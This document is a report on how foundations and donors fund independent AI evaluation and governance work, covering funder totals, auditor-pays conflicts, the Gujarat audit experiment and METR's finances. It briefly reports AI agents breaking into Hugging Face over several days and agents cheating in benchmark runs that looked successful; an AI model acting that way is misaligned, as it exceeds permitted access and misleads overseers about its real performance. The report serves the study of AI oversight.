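# Philanthropic Funding of AI Governance Infrastructure: Evaluation Organisations, Pilot Programmes and Coordination among Funders

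## What is AI governance infrastructure, and who funds it?

Philanthropic funding of AI governance infrastructure is the money that foundations and individual donors give to organisations that examine artificial intelligence from outside the companies building it. AI governance means the laws, standards, tests and agreements that societies use to try to steer the technology and limit its harms. The infrastructure is what must be in place before a test or inquiry can happen: standing organisations and their staff, computing power, access to AI models, data, and agreements with developers. Governments and AI companies pay for part of it, and foundations and donors pay for much of the rest, including some of the capacity for this work in poorer countries.

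OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, recently brought in two outside groups to investigate after its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) spent several days breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that one of the groups, the nonprofit laboratory Redwood Research, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work. A few days after that article, Coefficient Giving (2026), in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, put its newest support for Redwood at more than $70 million over two years.

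Most outside work on AI systems, including tests of a new model before its release, needs researchers, computing power and access to the model or to the developer's records. The researchers are expensive because the companies they examine also want to hire them. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a small nonprofit AI laboratory, described colleagues whose pay tripled or quadrupled when companies such as OpenAI and Google poached them. Coefficient Giving now encourages grantees to ask for higher salaries and more computing power. Funders can pay for both, but only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model or to internal records.

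### Organisations and forms of support

An evaluation organisation is a body outside the AI developers that tests AI systems or assesses developers' safety claims. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete. An audit is a narrower, structured assessment of a specific system or company by an outsider, with documented findings. A group can do useful evaluation for years, for instance by publishing benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), without auditing anyone.

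The form of a grant affects what such a group can do. Core support, also called general operating support, is money an organisation may spend on anything within its mission. A project grant pays for one piece of work with an end date. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed both kinds among its grants, including $1.61 million in general support for the nonprofit SeedAI and $37,000 for the biosecurity group SecureBio to improve AI benchmarks. A project grant can produce a better test, but it will not keep a team employed until the next model is released.

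In-kind support provides model access, usage credits, computing power or staff time instead of money. For example, *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, offers researchers up to $50,000 in credits for its own service, Tinker. Recipients cannot use credits to pay salaries or rent, or use them on another company's platform.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor puts money in and takes the tax deduction at once, then recommends grants later, sometimes years later. Money can therefore count as given long before any evaluator receives it. A pooled fund combines money from several funders under a shared decision process. The European AI & Society Fund is an example (*18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*). In aligned giving, funders agree on priorities but each makes its own grants.

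A single recipient often has several kinds of funder. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* that its commitments for 2025 came from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a Georgetown University research centre, and a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body.

### How the field grew

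Donors began to give seriously in 2015. That year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI's dangers, and Open Philanthropy began making grants that would reach tens of millions. OpenAI also began that year as a nonprofit and received about $137 million in donations over its first four years. Separate funding went to ethics and law. The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative at MIT and Harvard received $26 million between 2017 and 2022 from the Knight and Hewlett foundations, the Omidyar group and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Giving was small in both areas. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a careers guide from 80,000 Hours, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, puts all AI safety giving in 2017 at around $9 million.

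In 2023 ten foundations made the best-known joint announcement: the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, Democracy Fund, Omidyar Network, Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. The Ford Foundation said that together they were contributing more than $200 million to public-interest work on AI, under five priorities that US Vice President Kamala Harris had set out the same day: democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, the transparency and accountability of AI models and companies, and international rules.

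The MacArthur Foundation described the ten funders as "already investing" the $200 million, so they had committed at least part of it before the announcement. Neither foundation said over what period the group would spend it. The ten aligned their giving, but there was no $200 million fund to which outsiders could apply. Six of them later joined four others in Humanity AI, a coalition that promised $500 million over five years, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025).

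The safety funders grew much faster over the same period. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training and recruiting people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

### The funders today

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) has the most complete current figures for safety funders. Manifund is itself a small grantmaking platform, and it labels many of its numbers as best guesses. The table lists them alongside what other groups have announced.

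| Group | Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-safety funders | Coefficient Giving | $409M | about $1B expected | Commitments, some for several years | Manifund |
| | Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M expected | Mostly other donors' money, which Longview directs | Manifund |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Main yearly round only for 2026 | Manifund |
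| | Eight smaller funders | about $52M | about $318M expected | Sum of Manifund's entries; some have no 2025 figure | Manifund |
| Public-interest foundations | MacArthur, Ford, Omidyar and seven others | – | about $100M a year | Humanity AI's five-year pledge, divided evenly | Mellon Foundation |
| Science funders | Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M expected | AI safety research only | Manifund |
| Foundations tied to AI companies | OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M expected | AI safety only; an estimate | Manifund |
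| Development agencies | Aid and research agencies of richer countries | – | – | Money spread over country programmes, outside Manifund's count | – |
| Government AI institutes | UK AI Security Institute | – | over £27M | One pooled research fund, not the institute's budget | Manifund |

Some of these categories overlap. The British institute's research fund takes money from Schmidt Sciences and from Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Current AI, a partnership that works partly in poorer countries, combines government, foundation and company money. Longview mainly advises wealthy donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly organises the giving of Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined him as a second funder in 2026. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main source of Coefficient's money, so the field depends heavily on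 a few fortunes even though it has a dozen named funders.

The OpenAI Foundation's entry needs particular care because the foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Manifund found that by November 2026 the foundation had still not published the list of AI safety grants it had described in June as nearly final. Its visible giving is for other purposes. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. These grants are generous, but very little of the money is likely to fund the examination of AI systems.

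### Two groups with different fears

Safety funders and public-interest foundations both say they want AI to benefit people, but they worry about different harms. In its *Request for Proposals* on technical safety research, Coefficient asks researchers to prepare for "transformative" AI, meaning systems that would radically change the world, and for the risk that such systems could be misaligned, pursuing goals their makers never intended. It most fears harms that are largely in the future and could be catastrophic. The Ford Foundation and its partners wrote in 2023 about harms that AI systems were already causing, often to marginalised communities, and about threats to civil rights and workers' rights. Public-interest funders also worry about concentrated power. Omidyar Network, for example, wants Americans to be able to shape AI so that its opportunities do not end up "in the hands of a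 few".

Funders tend to support work on the AI risks that worry them. By 2023 MacArthur, Ford and others had given $3.7 million to the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded to study AI's effects on marginalised groups, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Several of the same foundations gave at least $1.9 million to the Algorithmic Justice League of Joy Buolamwini, known for her research on bias in facial recognition. Open Philanthropy provided most of the funding for the Center for AI Safety, which had just warned of a "risk of extinction" from AI. Coefficient's more recent *Request for Proposals* on AI governance sought work on catastrophic risk through policy, law, international coordination and technical governance. Humanity AI's latest open call (2026) offers $10 million to American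 nonprofits in education, labour and the arts.

Safety funders and public-interest foundations also know different people, which may matter as much as their difference in doctrine. Coefficient, Longview and several smaller safety funders find most grantees through their own research and contacts. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, guessed that only 30 to 60 people in the world do AI safety grantmaking. They move among a small circle of employers. Hazell went from Coefficient to the Astralis Foundation, and the head of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Public-interest foundations know civil-rights lawyers, unions, teachers and community organisers. Ford's current president, Heather Gerken, is a constitutional scholar, and Pollard (2026), in *The Ford Foundation, one of the world's largest grantmakers*, reports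 that she is rebuilding its grantmaking around democracy. None of Ford's seven new programmes has AI in its name, though several could pay for AI work. Funders in one network may not have heard of an evaluation group that belongs to the other.

Some funding crosses this division. The Packard Foundation, one of the ten foundations of 2023, lists two grants worth $450,000 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, meetings at which leading scientists discuss AI's risks, and labels the 2026 grant core support. Open Philanthropy and Omidyar Network have both funded EleutherAI's work. Outside evaluation also fits under the accountability of AI companies, one of the five priorities of 2023, but it is a much smaller share of what the public-interest foundations do.

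### How much money there is

The funders in Manifund's main table total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 figure is uncertain because Longview has taken down the page with its $200 million target, and the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate for a programme with no published grants. Without those two entries, the 2026 total is about $1.4 billion. If the public-interest foundations give at the pace of their Humanity AI pledge, philanthropic spending on AI safety and governance would be roughly $1.5 billion to $2 billion in 2026, compared with perhaps $600 million to $700 million in 2025.

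These sums are mostly commitments that grantees will spend over several years. Coefficient's $68 million renewal for Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress, covers three years. Some money appears twice, as when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes its own grants. The sums also include money for work outside AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classified 86% of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money as AI funding.

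The estimate also leaves out money from development agencies, government institutes and private gifts, and nearly all in-kind support, including computing power that Nvidia values at $250 million and has promised to British researchers over five years. Coefficient's public database omits even its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution. When Manifund published *Announcing Trace* in 2026, its Trace database had recorded $2.8 billion in grants since 2003, but Manifund warns that AI software assigned most of the subject labels and that some entries are guesses. 80,000 Hours puts the all-time total for AI safety funding at under $5 billion.

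Only part of each of these totals, and probably a modest part, funds independent evaluation of AI systems. Resolution's $160 million is for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Other large grants pay for training, career changes and policy advocacy. Redwood and Epoch are closer to independent evaluation, but both also do a good deal of other work.

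The companies being evaluated spend far more than the safety funders do. In February 2025 The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that large technology companies planned to put tens of billions of dollars into AI. Even if that means only $20 billion for all of them together, it is about 35 times what the safety funders gave in 2025. EleutherAI's annual budget was under $3 million when OpenAI had already spent more than $100 million on training a single model. Evaluators do not need to match these sums, since examining a model costs far less than building one. But they hire from the same pool of researchers and rent the same kinds of chips, and the companies' spending largely sets the price of both.

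## Why should philanthropy pay when companies and governments could?

An outside evaluation can be worth far more than it costs and still have no buyer. Suppose a thorough test of a new AI model costs $1 million, and 50 organisations, such as hospitals, banks, insurers and government departments, are deciding whether to use the model. If each would be $50,000 better off for reading the results, together they would gain $2.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than the test costs. But any one of them that commissioned the test alone would spend $1 million to gain $50,000.

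If 50 banks split the $1 million cost of evaluating an AI model, and the report were worth $50,000 to each, every bank would pay $20,000 and come out $30,000 ahead. But anyone can read a published report, including those who paid nothing. A bank that expects the others to cover the cost does better by keeping its $20,000, and a bank that expects them not to pay has no reason to pay first. Economists call such a report a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for others and the producer cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. The evaluator could instead keep the report private and sell copies, but at $50,000 each it would need 20 buyers to break even, and everyone else, including people the model might harm, would not see the findings.

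Test methods have the same problem, perhaps more severely, because they stay useful after any single report has gone out of date. The EU's AI Act, a Californian law and commitments that developers made in Seoul all call for assessments of serious risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that they largely leave the methods undefined. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, the paper argues that progress will depend partly on institutions that can maintain and update risk models. If a company funded such an institution, its competitors could use the models for free.

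This arithmetic explains why no single beneficiary will pay, but not why a foundation should. Governments can buy public goods with taxes, and often do. One party, the developer, might even value the evaluation at more than $1 million, because its sales could depend on a good result. But a developer wants a favourable report more than an accurate one, which makes it hard for an evaluator to accept its money.

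### The credit-rating precedent

Under the auditee-pays model, the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor. Credit-rating agencies have worked this way for half a century. They grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, and investors rely on the grades.

Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the bonds' issuers instead. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After the switch, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds where S&P's conflict of interest was greater, because the expected fees were higher or the bonds were of lower quality.

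By 2006, issuers were paying the rating agencies nearly $5 billion a year, according to Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs*. A bank that failed to get the top grade from one agency could take its securities to another (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*). A US Senate inquiry found that Moody's and S&P knew as early as 2006 that many high-risk mortgages were going bad, yet kept giving investment-grade ratings to securities built on them (HousingWire, *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*). In the first two weeks of July 2007, the agencies gave such ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and related securities, according to the Center for Public Integrity. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and S&P put another $7.35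 billion on watch. Insurance Journal (2011) found that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform law after the crash, had done little about who paid for ratings.

The crisis is weaker evidence than it appears, because an agency with a bad model of house prices would have made some of the same mistakes whoever paid it. HousingWire quotes one rating agency saying in its defence that, like many others, it had not foreseen the speed and extent of the housing downturn. The comparison around 1974 deals with this problem better, but its interpretation is disputed. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) studied the same changes and found that issuer-paid agencies became more accurate and timely in predicting default, relative to investor-paid ones. Bonsall suggests that a contract with the issuer improves the flow of non-public information to the agency.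 On this reading, S&P's higher ratings reflected better information and not just generosity.

Bonsall's finding matters for AI because outside evaluators are short of such information. A developer that has paid for an evaluation has a reason to give the evaluator access to that information.

Changing who pays does not remove bias either. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises research finding that investor-paid ratings favoured positions clients already held, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors. A rating agency's owners can matter too. *Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) found that Moody's gave more favourable ratings than S&P did to companies in which Moody's two largest shareholders had invested. This is an uncomfortable precedent for evaluators whose donors hold shares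 in AI companies.

The history of ratings therefore supports the claim that raters tend to favour whoever can reward them, especially when that party can also take its business elsewhere. This is a narrower claim than critics of the auditee-pays model sometimes make. Philanthropy removes the developer's fee, but evaluators may still lean towards their donors' preferences.

### The experiment in Gujarat

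Most evidence on who should pay auditors comes from retrospective studies of markets that changed for other reasons. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) instead changed a market themselves, working with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat.

Gujarat's High Court introduced compulsory environmental audits in 1996. Each plant with high pollution potential hired and paid a private auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules limited an audit team to 15 plants a year and an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and they allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants in the ordinary system paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit,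 while the researchers estimated that a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

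- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees ($900) per plant. This covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
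- In the second year pay also depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked a sample of the control plants, which had stayed under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

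The new rules made false reports of compliance about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the scheme. Some false reporting continued. At plants under the new rules, auditors placed 39% of particle readings in the suspicious band, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

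About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the treated plants than at the controls. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the experimenters' own research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the difference, which fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings.

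Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator mainly punishing extreme violations. When its own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%. Owners therefore had little to lose from an honest audit unless the regulator was likely to punish them.

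The researchers could not separate the effects of the four changes because there were too few plants to test each one alone. Reported pollution jumped at the treated plants when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though that comparison was not randomised. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and change nothing, and without assignment, a plant could still choose a lenient auditor. The package cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of perhaps $7,300, a figure they call far from definitive.

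The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation (3ie) was among the organisations that supported the research between 2009 and 2013. J-PAL reports that in 2015 the regulator extended random assignment across the state, using software that prevents officials and auditors from choosing who audits whom. Plants now pay for their own audits again, but the price is fixed and they cannot choose the auditor. Control over the money seems to matter more than its source.

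### What a foundation could copy

A foundation can easily pay an evaluator a fixed amount that is enough to do the work properly and does not depend on the result. Several foundations can share the cost through a pooled fund.

Re-checking is possible but harder than in Gujarat. A funder can pay a second group to repeat published tests on a model that anyone can use. But Gujarat's auditors and re-checkers used the same technology and standard procedures, while Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the state of the art in modelling AI risk. Two competent teams could disagree without either cheating. Developers also keep changing their systems. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so a re-check ten days later might measure something different. A bonus for accuracy has the same problem,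 because it requires a true value to compare the auditor's results with, and paying two teams to agree might only teach them to make the same mistakes.

Assigning auditors at random requires a pool of interchangeable auditors, which AI lacks. Brundage and colleagues estimate that nonprofits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of the most advanced AI. These organisations also specialise. Apollo Research, for instance, mostly tests for deception, and SecureBio assesses biological risks. For a given subject, there might be only one or two auditors to choose from.

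A foundation also cannot make a developer accept an evaluator that the foundation has assigned. It could send one to test a public product, but the developer decides who sees unreleased models and internal records. Brundage and colleagues note that this gives evaluators a reason to soften their findings, because they will want access to the next model too. With philanthropic funding, evaluators don't need to charge developers a fee, but they still depend on them for access. This is true even of METR, which refuses payment from the companies.

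Most obviously, philanthropy lacks the power to punish. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants in the sample. Even so, roughly 30% of plants failed to file an audit in each year of the trial, though some of them may not have had to. Accurate reports about AI might still influence customers, insurers or legislators, but the experiment provides no evidence on that. Funders do have leverage over systems they pay for. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, argue that development and philanthropic funders should make independent evaluation a condition of their money where no regulator requires it.

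### Six ways to pay

Evaluation organisations currently rely on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. In an appendix, Brundage and colleagues add four other possible sources, which are insurers, pools of money run by regulators, business customers in high-stakes or regulated sectors, and levies on the whole industry. They also include combinations of these. The table lists the six sources with their closest precedents, some of which come from Kalkar and colleagues.

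| Who pays | What favours it | What counts against it | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company assessed | It has the money, and a reason to grant access | It can look for a lenient assessor | Credit ratings since the 1970s |
| Philanthropy | The findings can be free to all, and need no new law | Few donors, and no power to compel access | The pool raised for the Gujarat trial |
| Insurers | They lose money if they misjudge a risk | They have less reason to study harms they do not cover | – |
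| A regulator-run pool | The company loses its choice of assessor | It needs a law and a capable regulator | Gujarat since 2015, in part |
| Customers | They need to know whether the system works | Each can wait for another to pay | Investor-paid ratings |
| An industry levy | Competitors share the cost | The industry may control the fund, or leave it | The International Accord, through which clothing brands fund factory-safety work |

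Brundage and colleagues think that payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention because it rewards accurate assessment more than pleasing the client. But they recommend none of the six, concluding that evidence on how the alternatives work is too limited, and call for research instead. Their restraint is notable because the paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, who could easily have recommended their own side of the business.

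Kalkar and colleagues are less cautious and want legislation that makes AI companies pay into a common fund. An administrator would pick the evaluator for each job, and a separately governed body would decide which evaluators qualify. Evaluators would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more failures. The design shares the most important feature of Gujarat's, which is that companies pay for evaluators but do not choose them. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, so they may not be disinterested, and they have no trial of their own to cite.

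Compulsory fees already fund oversight in some industries. American public companies must pay for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors, and drug companies have paid for the US government's review of new medicines since 1992. Voluntary funding is more fragile. Meta set up an irrevocable trust, with an initial $130 million over six years, for the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions on users' posts. Kalkar and colleagues observe that the board still relies entirely on Meta to top up the trust.

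A compulsory levy could be small. If AI companies together spent only $20 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $20 million, enough for 20 of the evaluations in the example above. But collecting it would require legal authority, which foundations don't have. A regulator-run pool is the most promising of the six based on the evidence from Gujarat, although that evidence comes from one industry in one state. Philanthropy's advantage is that it can start before such a pool exists.

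### The commercial market

A sceptic might reply that companies already buy this work. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a market study by the UK's technology department, DSIT, found that 524 firms in Britain sold AI assurance, meaning services that measure and communicate whether AI systems are trustworthy. These firms employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. The number of specialist firms had risen from 17 to 84 in about two years. If the market is growing this fast, donors may be subsidising services that customers would buy anyway.

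The 524 firms DSIT counted were the 84 specialists, 182 diversified firms, 33 companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house, and 225 AI developers. Almost half were therefore developers or in-house teams. Much of the market consists of advice, training and help with internal procedures. DSIT excluded nonprofits because they do not provide commercial services, so the figure is of little use for judging the organisations that foundations mainly support.

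The supply of independent checks was weaker than the headline suggests. DSIT found that outside firms struggled to get access to AI models, and that Britain had no system for judging the quality of their services. A year later, the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) still described third-party firms as a relatively small part of the market, and included a promise of £11 million for new assurance methods.

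Still, the objection is reasonable for some kinds of work. A bank that wants private advice on a system it plans to install can pay for the advice itself, so a foundation has little reason to help. The case for a grant is stronger when the evaluator will publish its findings or methods, because it cannot easily charge everyone who benefits.

### Laws that create paying customers

Legislation may change the market more than voluntary demand has. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that requires large developers of the most advanced AI to have annual independent audits from 2028. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require an assessment by licensed organisations every six months. Other states have moved more cautiously. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, creates an official designation for independent evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Connecticut is running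 a pilot programme with up to five such organisations, and Virginia has asked a commission whether they would be useful. In Europe, developers that sign the code of practice under the AI Act must undergo independent external evaluation where they can find qualified assessors.

Donors may still be needed after the law creates customers for audits, because a law that requires a company to get an audit often lets it choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat required audits from 1996, and by 2009 the requirement had produced a market in cheap, false reports. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no audit market in which someone other than the audited party hired the auditor. New legal demand could therefore worsen the conflict of interest that donors hoped to avoid.

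Philanthropy also has work to do both before and after the laws take effect. Illinois's audits begin in 2028, and someone must train auditors and develop methods before then. This is more pressing because the exception in the European code weakens developers' duty when qualified assessors are scarce. Grants that add competent evaluators make it harder for a developer to claim that it could not find any. After the laws take effect, donors could pay for something closer to Gujarat's re-checks. Brundage and colleagues recommend that philanthropists, along with companies, investors and insurers, fund public analysis of how good the audits and auditors are. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation.

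### Government institutes

Some governments already do the testing themselves. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding, compared with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The institute is funded by taxpayers and has no developers as customers, and on scale alone it addresses the public-good problem better than any nonprofit.

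Britain is unusual, though. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of such institutes at about $10 million, with a few dozen staff. They add that the institutes' mandates cover the most advanced models but not the systems that hospitals or welfare offices already use. (Their employer, Eticas, audits such systems.) Brundage and colleagues describe public reporting on governments' assessments as uncommon and limited, with the British institute a partial exception. A report that only officials can read does not help the other parties in the example of the 50.

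Government priorities can also shift with an election, and public salary scales make it difficult to hire people whom AI companies want. Kalkar and colleagues raise both worries about a future licensing body for evaluators, and they also apply to a testing institute. It is useful to have someone outside government who can test what the government has not, or disagree with it in public. That is a reason for some private funding, but not for using donations to build a second British institute.

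### Grants that let governments off the hook

If foundations keep evaluators in business, a finance ministry has less reason to fund them. Grants that displaced government money in this way would leave evaluators with little more money than before and a less dependable source of it.

Nobody seems to have measured directly whether philanthropy displaces public spending on AI evaluation. The British government built up its institute in the same years that donors were funding METR and other nonprofits, so private money at least did not prevent public spending there. Gujarat is more encouraging, because the pool raised for the study paid for a trial and the state then adopted a version that plants pay for. But Gujarat had a court-ordered audit scheme long before the researchers arrived, and its regulator had asked for their help. Where neither condition exists, a grant could easily become a permanent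 substitute for public money.

The risk of displacing public funding is probably higher when a foundation pays for a government's routine testing year after year than when it pays for an untried method or a critic of the government's own tests. A ministry was unlikely to fund either of those soon. Waiting for public money also has a drawback, because developers will release more models in the meantime.

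### Donors without a public mandate

Foundations are run by unelected people who influence which dangers the public hears about when they decide which evaluators survive. This objection is more serious than the others because better financing does not answer it, and a very generous donor makes it worse. A few donors provide most AI safety money. If a harm worries none of them, it may go unexamined, and people may mistake the absence of findings for evidence of safety.

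The best defence of donors, who have no public mandate, is that they pay for evidence rather than decisions. A foundation cannot ban a model or fine a company. Legislators can ignore an evaluator's results, and anyone can challenge them if the evaluator publishes its methods. The usual alternative is evaluation by the developers, who have no public mandate either. The 35 members of the public in DSIT's focus groups did not think that assurance by profit-motivated developers alone would be trustworthy. One participant said, "We need a body we can trust, not the makers of this stuff."

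That reply is more convincing about the findings than about the choice of what to study. Kalkar and colleagues argue that evaluators should not decide for themselves which risks warrant regulation, and the same reasoning applies to their funders. Funders can give up some of that power. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from the US government and the motor industry, has independent committees evaluate its projects without the sponsors' involvement. Kalkar and colleagues propose an allocation committee with fixed terms and rules on conflicts of interest. A foundation could let a similar committee choose its evaluations without waiting for a law, but it would sometimes have to pay for work on harms it is not very worried about.

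## How are independent evaluation organisations financed?

METR spent $8.2 million in 2024, its first full year as a separate nonprofit. According to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, half of this, about $4.1 million, went on salaries. The rest covered other expenses, which for an evaluator include computing, security and payments to outside contractors.

### What an evaluation organisation pays for

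The largest cost is staff whom AI companies would also hire. In a fundraising appeal, METR said it needs people who follow research on training closely, because developers' arguments about the safety of their models increasingly depend on details of how those models were trained. It added that fundraising limited its recruiting to some degree, especially given "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies.

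None of the staff listed in METR's 2024 filing received more than about $275,000 in total. Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for testing AI, offered $250,000 to $500,000 in its job advertisement *Research Scientist/Research Engineer*. METR now advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page. At $400,000 each, 20 researchers would cost $8 million a year, nearly METR's total spending in 2024.

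Developers charge for their models by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a little shorter than a word. Tests of AI agents use many tokens, because an agent can work for hours on one task and the evaluator must run it repeatedly to get a reliable result. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant for computing from Coefficient Giving in July 2026. In its appeal to donors, *Fund Scalable Democratic Oversight of AI*, the nonprofit Transluce hoped to expand its computing budget tenfold. Computing still seems to cost these groups less than staff do. Epoch received $22.7 million for general support three months after its computing grant, though some of that may also go on computing.

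Building tests takes longer than running them, and evaluation organisations have to keep building new ones. METR's best-known measure compares AI agents with skilled people, so METR has to pay people to attempt the same tasks. Most of the original tasks took them eight hours or less. By late 2025 the best models could complete many of these, and METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes work on longer ones. If contractors cost $100 an hour and three people attempt each of 100 tasks, the bill is $240,000 for eight-hour tasks and $4.8 million for tasks that take four working weeks. These figures exclude the cost of designing the tasks and testing models on them.

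METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a benchmark built with Epoch in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some that would take a person weeks. METR also found that agents had cheated in some runs that looked successful, so someone has to check the successes as well as the failures. Transluce planned to spend 60% of its new money on existing research, including staff, computing and infrastructure, and only 15% on applying its methods to new models and urgent public concerns.

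Security is a smaller cost, but evaluators need it because developers won't share secrets with a group that might leak them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Apollo Research was working towards formal security certification when it published *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). METR's *Updates* page reports that in 2026 attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A group that tests two models a year needs much the same protection as one that tests ten, so security takes up a larger share of a small evaluator's budget.

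### METR's donors

METR relies almost entirely on donations, which supplied 99.7% of its $13.6 million income in 2024. The rest came from investments, and METR earned nothing from services. It spent less than it received and ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, enough for about eight months at that year's rate of spending.

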